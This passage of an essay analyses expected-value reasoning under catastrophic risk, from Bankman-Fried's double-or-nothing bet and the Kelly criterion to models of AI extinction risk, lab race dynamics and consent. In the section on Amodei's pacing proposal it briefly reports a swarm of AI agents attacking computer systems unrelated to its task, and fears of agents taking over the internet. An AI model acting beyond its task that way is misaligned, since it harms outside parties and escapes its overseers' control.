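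For an effect of this size, a researcher can at least look for evidence, such as whether companies used earlier safety work mainly to release products sooner. With an effect of one in 10¹⁵, it is hard to imagine any observation that would show whether the researcher was helping or doing harm. Multiplied by 10²³ future people, that effect could be a gain or loss of 100 million lives.

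## Repeated bets and the risk of losing everything

Expected value reasoning can also lead to disaster through a series of bets at good odds, even when no single bet involves a tiny probability. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen put the best-known example to Bankman-Fried, ten months before Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian and felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about wellbeing, which means valuing every gamble at exactly its expected value.

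Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first checked that people wouldn't have settled the second Earth anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know the odds. But he went along with the hypothetical, though he never gave a plain yes. When Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

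Each round multiplies the expected value of the world by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02.

| Rounds played | Expected value (start = 1) | Value if the world survives | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.10 | 32 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1,024 | 0.12% |
| 50 | 2.69 | about 10¹⁵ | 1 in 420 trillion |

After ten rounds the expected value is up by 22%, but the world has almost certainly ended. Someone who maximizes expected value never has a reason to stop, because one more round always adds 2%. Yet if they never stop, the world is certain to end eventually, so the expected value of that plan is zero, which is worse than not playing at all. They therefore have no best plan, because whatever number of rounds they choose, playing one more has a higher expected value.

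### How FTX became the standard example

Bankman-Fried also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm that held mostly cryptocurrencies. The appeals court's opinion in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026) describes what happened when cryptocurrency prices fell. Alameda's net worth dropped from over $40 billion in late 2021 to around $10 billion in June 2022, and lenders recalled some of their loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay lenders with FTX customers' money. On November 2 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days later. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. According to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026), the trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion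 for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

The coin toss came up again at Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024. Ellison had testified that he would toss a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world at least twice as good. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports that Judge Lewis Kaplan treated this way of thinking as a reason for a sentence long enough to keep Bankman-Fried from committing more crimes. Kaplan gave him 25 years. That month, Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) reprinted Bankman-Fried's exchange with Cowen, who co-writes the blog.

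Effective altruists had reason to be embarrassed. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice within the movement, had interviewed Bankman-Fried in 2022 as a positive example of an ambitious career. Six days after the bankruptcy, 80,000 Hours added a note to the interview withdrawing the endorsement.

But the fraud and the style of betting were separate failings. Staking all of one's own money on a coin toss is reckless but honest, while secretly taking a customer's money is fraud even if it goes into a good investment that pays. On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that his investments were sound and would have covered everything he owed. Parker answered that Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed that he could return it.

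Some of the bets made money. White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that FTX's investments, particularly a stake in Anthropic, helped substantially to repay customers. Alameda had bought the stake for $500 million, and one estimate valued it at $1.4 billion by the time of the sentencing. In *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*, White reports that Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and deserves no lighter sentence for paying some of it back.

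The two failings may still have had a common source. Kaplan thought that Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong but "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught", according to Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026). If so, he was treating a crime as another gamble, with prison as a possible outcome. That is a serious objection to letting expected value override every rule, including the rule against stealing, but not to using the same arithmetic to choose between honest options.

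### The St Petersburg game and Bernoulli's answer

In the interview, Cowen called his game a St Petersburg paradox, after a puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The expected prize is

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …,

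which has no limit. A person who goes by expected money should therefore pay any price to play. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's guess that few of us would pay even $25. At that price, the player would lose money in 15 games out of 16.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the classic solution in 1738. He proposed that the utility of money grows with its logarithm, so that every doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 is then as good as going from $1 million to $2 million. For a player with no other money, the expected utility of the game is

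½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ⅛ ln 8 + … = 2 ln 2 = ln 4,

so playing is exactly as good as receiving $4 for certain.

This solves the problem in Nicolaus's game but not in every game like it. Constantin points out in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that the problem returns if the prizes grow fast enough. With prizes of $4, $16, $256 and so on, each the square of the one before, even the expected logarithm is infinite.

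Logarithmic utility also makes ruin infinitely bad. The logarithm of a person's wealth falls without limit as the wealth approaches zero, so someone with this utility function would never stake everything on a bet they might lose, however good the odds.

### The Kelly criterion

Professional gamblers can reach the same rule without any theory of how much money matters to them. Suppose someone can bet on a coin every day at even money, meaning that they win or lose the amount they stake, and they guess right 75% of the time. If they always stake a fraction f of their money, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long series they win about three rounds in four, so in a typical round their money grows by a factor of

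(1 + f)^0.75 × (1 − f)^0.25.

The best f is also the one that makes the logarithm of this factor as large as possible. The logarithm is 0.75 ln(1 + f) + 0.25 ln(1 − f), and it peaks where its slope is zero:

0.75 / (1 + f) = 0.25 / (1 − f), which gives f = 0.5.

So the gambler should stake half their money each round. Their total then grows by about 14% a round (1.5^0.75 × 0.5^0.25 ≈ 1.14). The Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published the general rule in 1956.

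| Share staked each round | Long-run growth per round | Growth of expected wealth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6% | 5% |
| 25% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 14% | 25% |
| 75% | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| 90% | −9% | 45% |
| 100% | ruin | 50% |

Expected wealth keeps rising as the gambler stakes a larger share of their money each round, but above 50% their money typically grows more slowly over many rounds, and above about 84% it shrinks. A gambler who stakes everything each round has a 76% chance of being broke within five rounds (1 − 0.75⁵). After 50 rounds, their expected wealth is over 600 million times the starting sum, but only about one in 1.8 million such gamblers has any money left. Staking 50% typically gives growth of 14% a round, which compounds to about 700 times the starting sum over the same period.

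Bankman-Fried discussed the same coin in a 2020 Twitter thread, which Constantin quotes. He accepted that someone with logarithmic utility and $100,000 should stake $50,000 on it. He then considered a bet that wins 10% of the time and pays 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake is $10,000, but he said he would risk more like $50,000 because his own utility was closer to linear, meaning that each extra dollar was worth almost as much to him as the last. Someone who repeatedly staked half their money on that bet would still get richer by about 26% a round, compared with 81% at the Kelly stake.

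Constantin thinks Bankman-Fried misunderstood the rule by treating it as a matter of taste. On this view, the rule doesn't depend on logarithmic utility, because a person who follows it will almost certainly end up with more money in the long run than one who stakes any other fixed share. This is true, but it doesn't cover the rare winning streaks that make staking everything best on average. Constantin also writes that these streaks have zero probability and yet count towards the expected value. A commenter objected that an outcome with zero probability adds nothing to an average. After 50 rounds, the streak has a small but positive probability, and its payoff is large enough to make up for it. Bankman-Fried's conclusion therefore follows from his assumptions, and a critic has to reject one of them.

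Bankman-Fried assumed that his utility was linear in money. He planned to give his fortune away, and the world's problems are so expensive to solve that he didn't expect to run out of good uses for it. When Wiblin suggested that an altruist could sensibly be much more open to gambling $10 billion for an even chance of $20 billion or nothing, he completely agreed. Constantin has a better argument against this assumption, which is that a donor funds the best projects first. The second $10 billion goes to weaker organisations and less urgent work, so even a person who values every life equally should be cautious with money, because the second $10 billion does less good than the first.

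This caution still allows a lot of risk. Bankman-Fried told Wiblin that when he started FTX, he gave it only a 20% chance of succeeding. As Constantin says, anybody should take that chance at a hugely profitable company, because a founder whose company fails can usually go on to do something else.

### Technologies that stake everything

Scott Alexander applied Kelly's rule to AI in his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, a reply to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had compared opponents of AI to the campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who felt sure they were protecting humanity. He argued that by making nuclear power so expensive, those campaigners kept the world dependent on fossil fuels and helped to cause climate change.

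Alexander agrees about nuclear power. He thinks science and technology are excellent bets, despite leaded petrol, thalidomide and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, because society mostly recovered from the failures and kept the successes. But he argues that a gambler shouldn't stake everything on even an excellent bet, and that "pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%." If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, a few people might die in accidents and everyone else would live in abundance. If they tried ten like AI at the same odds, there would be a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone would be dead.

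The argument gives a good reason to treat extinction differently from other losses. A country that builds too few nuclear plants can build more later, and one that has an accident can close them, but nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. A long record of beneficial technologies is therefore weak evidence for accepting one with a substantial risk of extinction.

Kelly's rule is harder to apply to AI catastrophe because it is a rule for choosing how much to bet, and humanity can't put half of itself out of reach of an AI system that could kill everyone. Testing the system more carefully would make a loss less likely, but everyone's life would still be at stake.

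The rule is also far too strict if taken literally. Alexander allows that the first vaccination may have had a 1 in 100 billion chance of creating a germ that killed everyone, and he doesn't think vaccinating was a mistake. On a logarithmic scale where extinction counts as zero, even that chance gives vaccination an expected utility of minus infinity. Avoiding vaccines has the same expected utility, because humanity might die out from something else. Since this is true of every option, the rule can't rank them. So he must be using a looser principle, that people should be very reluctant to risk everything. But people who want to build advanced AI and people who want to stop it could both accept that principle and disagree about whether a 1% risk is small enough.

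People who count every life equally reject the assumption behind the rule as well, because for them value is proportional to the number of lives. They would prefer a 51% chance of two Earths to one Earth for certain, and Kelly's formula gives them no reason to refuse. Someone whose utility was the square root of the number of lives would refuse at 51% but accept if the chance of survival was above 71%. Someone with logarithmic utility would refuse at any chance below 100%. All three can agree about every probability in the game and about what happens to a gambler who keeps playing.

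Someone who dislikes Cowen's game therefore needs a moral reason to value the second Earth less than the first. One possible reason is that humanity's survival matters in itself, apart from the number of people alive. A second Earth would add people, but it wouldn't make up for the end of everything humanity has begun. A critic of the game could also object that nobody asked the inhabitants of the first Earth whether they wanted to play.

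### Averages over time and averages over outcomes

The physicist Ole Peters traces the problem to a mistake about averages rather than about morality. He founded ergodicity economics, which starts from the difference between an average over time and an average over outcomes. Whether one person tosses a coin 1,000 times or 1,000 people each toss a coin once, about 500 tosses will land heads. Physicists call a process ergodic when the two averages agree.

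Wealth often doesn't behave this way. Suppose a player's money grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails. The average of the two outcomes is a 5% gain per round. But one win and one loss multiply the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over time a typical player loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, the average wealth across all possible outcomes is about 131 times the starting sum, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has only about 0.5% of that starting sum.

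A person lives through only one sequence of outcomes, so Peters thinks they should maximize growth over time. Defenders of this approach say it explains why people should refuse Cowen's repeated bet even if extra lives matter just as much.

Critics reply that ergodicity economics is just an argument against risk neutrality, which expected utility theory never required. For bets on a share of one's wealth, maximizing growth over time is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, so Bernoulli's utility function leads to the same choices. Defenders answer that they derive the logarithm from the way the bets compound rather than assuming it as a preference. They can therefore be risk-neutral about bets whose results add up, such as separate donations to buy bednets, and cautious about bets that multiply everything a person has.

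This is a useful distinction, but it can't persuade someone who is risk-neutral about the final outcome. Suppose 500 worlds each play a game with a 90% chance of doubling their value and a 10% chance of destruction. After 59 rounds, about one will be left, and it will be worth 576 quadrillion times as much as at the start. Peters would point out that a typical world is gone. A risk-neutral utilitarian already knows that, and thinks the surviving world is valuable enough to outweigh the loss of the other 499. Expected value includes all those losses, so the two disagree about how much the losses matter.

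Time averages also give little guidance when a bet can cause extinction. If humanity plays forever, any constant risk will end in ruin, whether it is 50% a round or one in a million. The long-run growth rate is equally bad in both cases, although the one-in-a-million game would probably last for hundreds of thousands of rounds. And if humanity bets only once, there is no long run to average over.

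### How small risks accumulate

For any limited period, we can calculate how much a repeated risk adds up to. If the chance of catastrophe is r in each year, and each year's risk is independent of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of catastrophe.

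| Risk each year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |

A yearly risk that sounds tolerable can therefore be unacceptable if it continues indefinitely. The same is true of AI development if every new generation of systems brings a new chance of catastrophe. Humanity would have a 35% chance of surviving ten generations if the risk were 10% each time, and a 90% chance if it were 1%. Alexander's figure of 1 in 1,024 is so small because he used even odds, which are much worse than most AI developers would accept as an estimate.

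The calculation is wrong if the risk changes. Suppose the risk is 1% this year and falls by a twentieth every year as people learn to make the technology safer. The total chance of catastrophe is then only about 18%, however long humanity lasts. Ruin is certain in the long run only if the risk stays high or falls too slowly.

Multiplying the yearly chances can also mislead when people don't know the risk. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each generation of AI carries a 1% risk or a 50% risk. The average is 25.5%, and ten independent bets at that risk would leave a 5% chance of survival. But if the true risk is the same every time, the chance of surviving all ten is the average of 90% and 0.1%, or about 45%. Surviving the first few generations would also be evidence that the lower figure is right.

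Refusing a bet doesn't remove the risks that humanity already faces. Alexander himself finds it depressing to imagine a world that never tries to build AI and dies of something else a century or two later. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% risk every year, and a new technology would bring a single 5% risk but lower the yearly risk to 0.01% afterwards. Using the technology would raise the total risk over ten years from 1% to 5.1%, but lower the total risk over a century from 9.5% to 5.9%. These figures are invented, and anyone applying the argument to a real technology has to show that it would reduce later risk enough to outweigh the initial risk.

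### Paying to avoid ruin

Most people who use expected value to argue for caution do the opposite of what Bankman-Fried described to Cowen. A donor to AI safety research may lose the whole donation, and a government may waste billions of dollars on it, but either can recover and make other choices later. They give up a limited amount to make an unlimited loss less likely, like someone buying insurance.

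Kelly's reasoning supports such payments even when their expected value in money is negative. Someone with logarithmic utility who faces a 1% chance of losing 90% of their wealth has an expected loss of 0.9% of their wealth, but would pay up to 2.3% of it to remove the danger. A gambler who wants to avoid ruin should therefore be willing to spend more on precautions than a risk-neutral one.

A precaution can also be a reckless bet. If a government threatened nuclear war to stop another country from building AI, it would be risking one catastrophe to prevent a different one. Acting for the sake of safety would not excuse it from including that risk in its calculation.

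Bankman-Fried spent money on preventing catastrophes but took enormous risks to earn it. In the interview with Cowen, he said he would give his next million dollars to preparing for pandemics, and Wiblin introduced him as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. The charge of betting until ruin applies to how he made his money, and it would also apply to any AI developer who accepted a chance of extinction in return for faster growth or a richer future.

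Longtermists who spend money only on safety may still have to accept Cowen's game in principle. If someone offered a 51% chance of doubling the value of the whole future and a 49% chance of losing everything, a person who counts all future lives equally and maximizes their expected number would have to accept. To refuse, they must either hold that the second half of the doubled future would be worth less than the first, or choose by another rule, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

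## The developers' bet on advanced AI

If a company builds advanced AI while its own researchers see a substantial chance of extinction, it is playing something like Cowen's game with other people's lives. Almost none of those people have any say in what the company does.

This was Jacob Coxon's complaint when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure surrounding it, rather than fake. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that Coxon thought Anthropic considered itself the only responsible lab and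 was racing to reach superintelligence first for that reason. Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he doesn't gain if Anthropic's valuation rises, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had made a similar charge against governments in February. Courthouse News quotes him as saying they were letting companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17% chance of death, which isn't far from some developers' estimates. But a roulette player gains little by surviving, while developers expect AI to bring enormous benefits.

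Joanna Bryson, who writes about AI policy, makes a different accusation in *Anthropic's AI Psychosis Is Covering Up a Gambling Problem* (2026), one that doesn't depend on extinction. She fears that Anthropic's agents could take down much of the internet. She thinks the company is badly overextended and wants money and power without legal responsibility for what its models do. Her claim that it is overextended is doubtful, since Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), credits Anthropic with two profitable quarters in a row.

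Her point about responsibility is stronger. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of earning a company $10 billion and a 10% chance of costing the public $200 billion. The company's expected gain is $9 billion, while the public's expected loss is $20 billion. Making the company pay for the damage would remove its reason to take this bet. The threat of lawsuits can't deter a company from risking extinction in the same way, because nobody would be left to sue.

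### The break-even risk of building

Developers can defend their bet with the same arithmetic that others use to urge caution. Suppose the choice is between building advanced AI now and never building it. Let G be the gain if it goes well, L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, and p the probability of catastrophe. Building has the higher expected value when

(1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G / (G + L).

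| Gain, compared with everything now at stake | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1% |
| One tenth | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Ten times | 91% |

Two people who both put the risk at 10% can therefore reach opposite conclusions. Someone who expects successful AI to make the world twice as good should build it, while someone who expects only a 5% improvement should refuse. Arguing about p(doom) won't settle their disagreement, which is about how good success would be.

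Scott Aaronson wrote in 2023 that he might accept a risk of about 2% for humanity to learn the answers to its greatest questions. By this formula, he values those answers at about 1/49 of everything at stake. Alternatively, he may value them more highly but be especially reluctant to risk extinction.

The formula treats never building as safe. If AI would also prevent other disasters, p has to be the extra risk that building adds.

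### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) tried to put a value on the gain. That paper is about whether to use the technology at all, while his later model is about how much to spend on reducing AI risk. In the 2023 paper, he estimates that an average American values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the roughly $40,000 they consume in a year.

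In the simplest version of Jones's model, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. The risk is equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption (1% of six times consumption), so the first year is worthwhile. If the risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, and people should never start using AI. He calls both risk figures "completely made up".

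How long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, utility is logarithmic, as in Daniel Bernoulli's solution to the St Petersburg game. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should then use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survived but give them a one in three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

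Jones's second version replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the second and third rows, utility has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth doesn't justify much risk. With a coefficient of 2, if an average American's life today has a value of 6, no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. The gain is at most 1 and the loss is 6, so the break-even risk is 1/7, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, which lowers the break-even risk to about 7%.

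The strongest case for risking extinction comes from medicine rather than economic growth, because longer lives make far more difference than greater wealth. In the last column, AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra consumption soon adds little, but in this model extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, a 10% chance of extinction is too great a risk to take for wealth alone, but it is acceptable if people also live twice as long.

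Giving the future more weight sharpens this contrast. With a risk aversion of 2 and unlimited consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If the death rate halves, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer.

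Jones points out that poor people have more reason to gamble. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times their consumption. A yearly risk of 2% costs them only 5% of their consumption, so they should accept the bet the average American refuses. But the model assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, and poor people have good reason to doubt that.

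Like Jones's spending model, this one counts extinction as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths, an assumption he acknowledges many people would reject. It also leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) does consider waiting. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play it are safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die of disease and old age. About 170,000 people die every day. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

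He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. The gain is 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the break-even risk is

1,360 / (1,360 + 40) ≈ 97%.

If AI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 20/60, or 33%.

These figures assume that a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. But the break-even risk would be 83% even if the value of a life grew only with the square root of its length. The result depends much more on assuming a lifespan of 1,400 years and counting only people who already exist. Bostrom counted future generations in *Astronomical Waste*, and there he argued for accepting enormous delays to lower the risk.

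The mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a forum discussion of the paper, one participant replied to critics that voters and governments also give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That describes politics fairly, but it doesn't justify ignoring those people. Many people alive today also want humanity to survive them, and a calculation that counts only the length of their lives leaves this out.

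Waiting to build superintelligence may be better than building it now or never building it. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk falls with each year of delay as safety research advances, but some people die before they can benefit. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the same forum gives these optimal delays.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
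|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

People should wait longest when the initial risk is high and progress is neither very fast nor very slow. A long delay is unnecessary if progress is very fast, and useless if it is very slow, unless the risk is extreme.

However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years only if the young and the old are equally likely to die. The actual rate is about 0.75%, or 170,000 deaths a day. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the model's best delay is eight months. That becomes roughly nine years if the death rate starts at 0.75% and rises to about 1% as today's population ages. Bostrom's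 own method can therefore support a long wait at risks that some developers consider realistic.

Bostrom recommends reaching advanced AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can test the finished system. But he warns that a pause could move development into secret or military programmes, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

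### If others will build it anyway

A developer may be unable to choose whether advanced AI gets built. If a rival will build it anyway, the developer should compare the risk of staying out with the risk of taking part. The benefits of AI then have little effect on the comparison, because somebody will produce them either way.

Suppose the risk is 15% if only careless companies build advanced AI. A more careful company would face a 10% risk, and if it joins the race, it has a 30% chance of building the system that decides the outcome. The total risk is then

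0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 15% = 13.5%.

Joining lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points, which in expectation saves about 125 million people now alive. The company can therefore justify taking part even if it thinks a 10% risk is far too high for anyone to accept. But an extra competitor may also make every developer hurry. If that adds two points to the risk, the total becomes 15.5%, and the company has made the world more dangerous by joining.

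Every competitor can use this argument. Three companies may each believe that its own risk is 10% and that each of the others' is 15%. At most one can be right, but all three will join the race. A company has strong financial reasons to believe that it is the careful one, so outsiders should want better evidence than its own opinion.

Competition can also trap companies that care only about safety. Imagine two companies that can each slow down or race. The table shows one company's estimates of the chance of extinction, and its rival's estimates are the same with the roles reversed.

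| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows down | 5% | 25% |
| This company races | 8% | 20% |

This company should slow down if its rival does, but race if the rival races, because leaving the lead to a careless rival would be even worse. It should race whenever it thinks the rival is more than 37.5% likely to race. Two companies that distrust each other can therefore end up with a 20% risk, although both would prefer the 5% they could have had.

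In this example, an agreement that each company can verify would be enough, because neither gains by cheating. If profit or power made racing attractive even when the rival slowed down, the companies would also need penalties for breaking the agreement. According to Market Realist, Stuart Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies want to slow down but can't do it alone because their investors would fire them. If so, a government could help by making them all slow down together.

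The argument from competition can justify building while no agreement is possible, but it can't justify opposing an agreement. A company that builds only because others would do it anyway should welcome rules that bind everybody.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for such rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gives is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with its task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

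He proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes cooperation difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

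Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Even someone who counts only people now alive might accept such a delay. About 170,000 people die each day, so a year's delay would forgo at most about 62 million lives, and that many only if AI would have saved everyone who died that year. Lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 8% saves 166 million lives in expectation. On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

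Amodei doesn't want to slow down unconditionally. In *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026) quotes Amodei's condition that a deal with China must have "ironclad verifiability", unless it is so limited that cheating wouldn't be a military threat to survival. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) uses the fear of losing to China as an argument against the plan. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities would matter, how long the lead would have to last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

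How much extinction risk a race can justify depends on how bad losing to a rival country would be compared with extinction. Suppose someone considers Chinese domination a tenth as bad as extinction, and racing would lower its probability by 50 percentage points. Racing is then justified only if it raises the risk of extinction by at most five points. If the lead would bring only a modest advantage, it would justify much less added risk.

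In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build it, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says Anthropic can lower the risk for everyone by developing safety methods that other companies copy, but admits that leading the field also speeds it up. He calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

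He is right that a single p(doom) can hide how much depends on people's choices. But this makes the companies more responsible for the risk, because their own choices can reduce it. A company that releases a system today also exposes people to today's risk, even if the risk falls later. The whole bet depends on the claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

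Karpf also questions why Amodei should help decide how fast everyone may develop AI when his company, Anthropic, is winning the race. This objection would matter even if Amodei's estimates were perfect.

### Consent and expected benefit

People impose risks on one another all the time without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airlines endanger people who live under flight paths. Most of us accept this because the risks are tiny, we impose similar ones on others, elected governments set the rules, and victims can claim compensation.

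None of these reasons applies well to a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. That is about 1% a year, higher than the average person's 0.75% yearly chance of dying from all causes combined. Most people impose no comparable risk on AI developers. Governments have allowed the companies to continue, but that is much weaker than a public decision to accept such a risk, and compensation would be impossible.

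Bostrom's comparison with surgery shows why it would not be enough for developers to reply that the bet is good for people on average. A surgeon who is sure that an operation has excellent odds still needs the patient's permission, and has to respect a refusal even if the operation would probably help. The usual exception is an emergency in which the patient can't answer, which doesn't apply to humanity.

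But patients can each decide for themselves, whereas nobody can refuse superintelligence without refusing it for everyone else. If every person had a veto, a single objector could keep a cure from millions of dying people, who haven't consented to a delay either. Unanimous consent is therefore an impossible standard for either building superintelligence or delaying it.

A bet on AI that benefits people on average can also leave some of them worse off. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want AI soon than people who are young and comfortable. If AI would add 20 years to the life of everyone who survived it, a person with five years left should accept a risk of dying from it of up to 80% (20/25), but a person with 60 years left should accept only up to 25% (20/80). At a risk of 50%, building AI would raise the older person's life expectancy and lower the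 younger one's. To justify the bet to each of them in this example, developers would have to keep the risk at or below 25%.

There is also a moral difference between killing people and failing to save them. If a company builds AI and loses the bet, it kills people who would otherwise have lived. If it waits, people die of diseases that it might have helped to cure. Someone who thinks that causing a death is k times as bad as failing to prevent one should build only if

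p < G / (G + k × L).

When the gain equals the loss, the break-even risk is 50% if k is 1, but only 9% if k is 10. A strict utilitarian would reject the distinction and set k at 1. Most people accept some version of the distinction, since few would let a doctor kill one healthy person to save two patients.

A decision by accountable governments is the closest practical substitute for everyone's consent. Amodei himself writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". But the United States, where the leading companies are based, has only about 4% of the world's population, and everyone else would face the same risk of extinction without a vote. An international agreement would give at least some of them a say and make it harder for countries to cheat. The public also can't accept or reject a risk that companies keep to themselves, so sharing even a rough figure like Hubinger's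 is better than saying nothing.

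## Decision rules that do not maximise expected value

Someone can accept every probability and value in these calculations and still refuse to maximise expected value. Philosophers, economists and regulators have developed other decision rules, mostly for cases in which the probabilities are unreliable or the worst outcome is intolerable.

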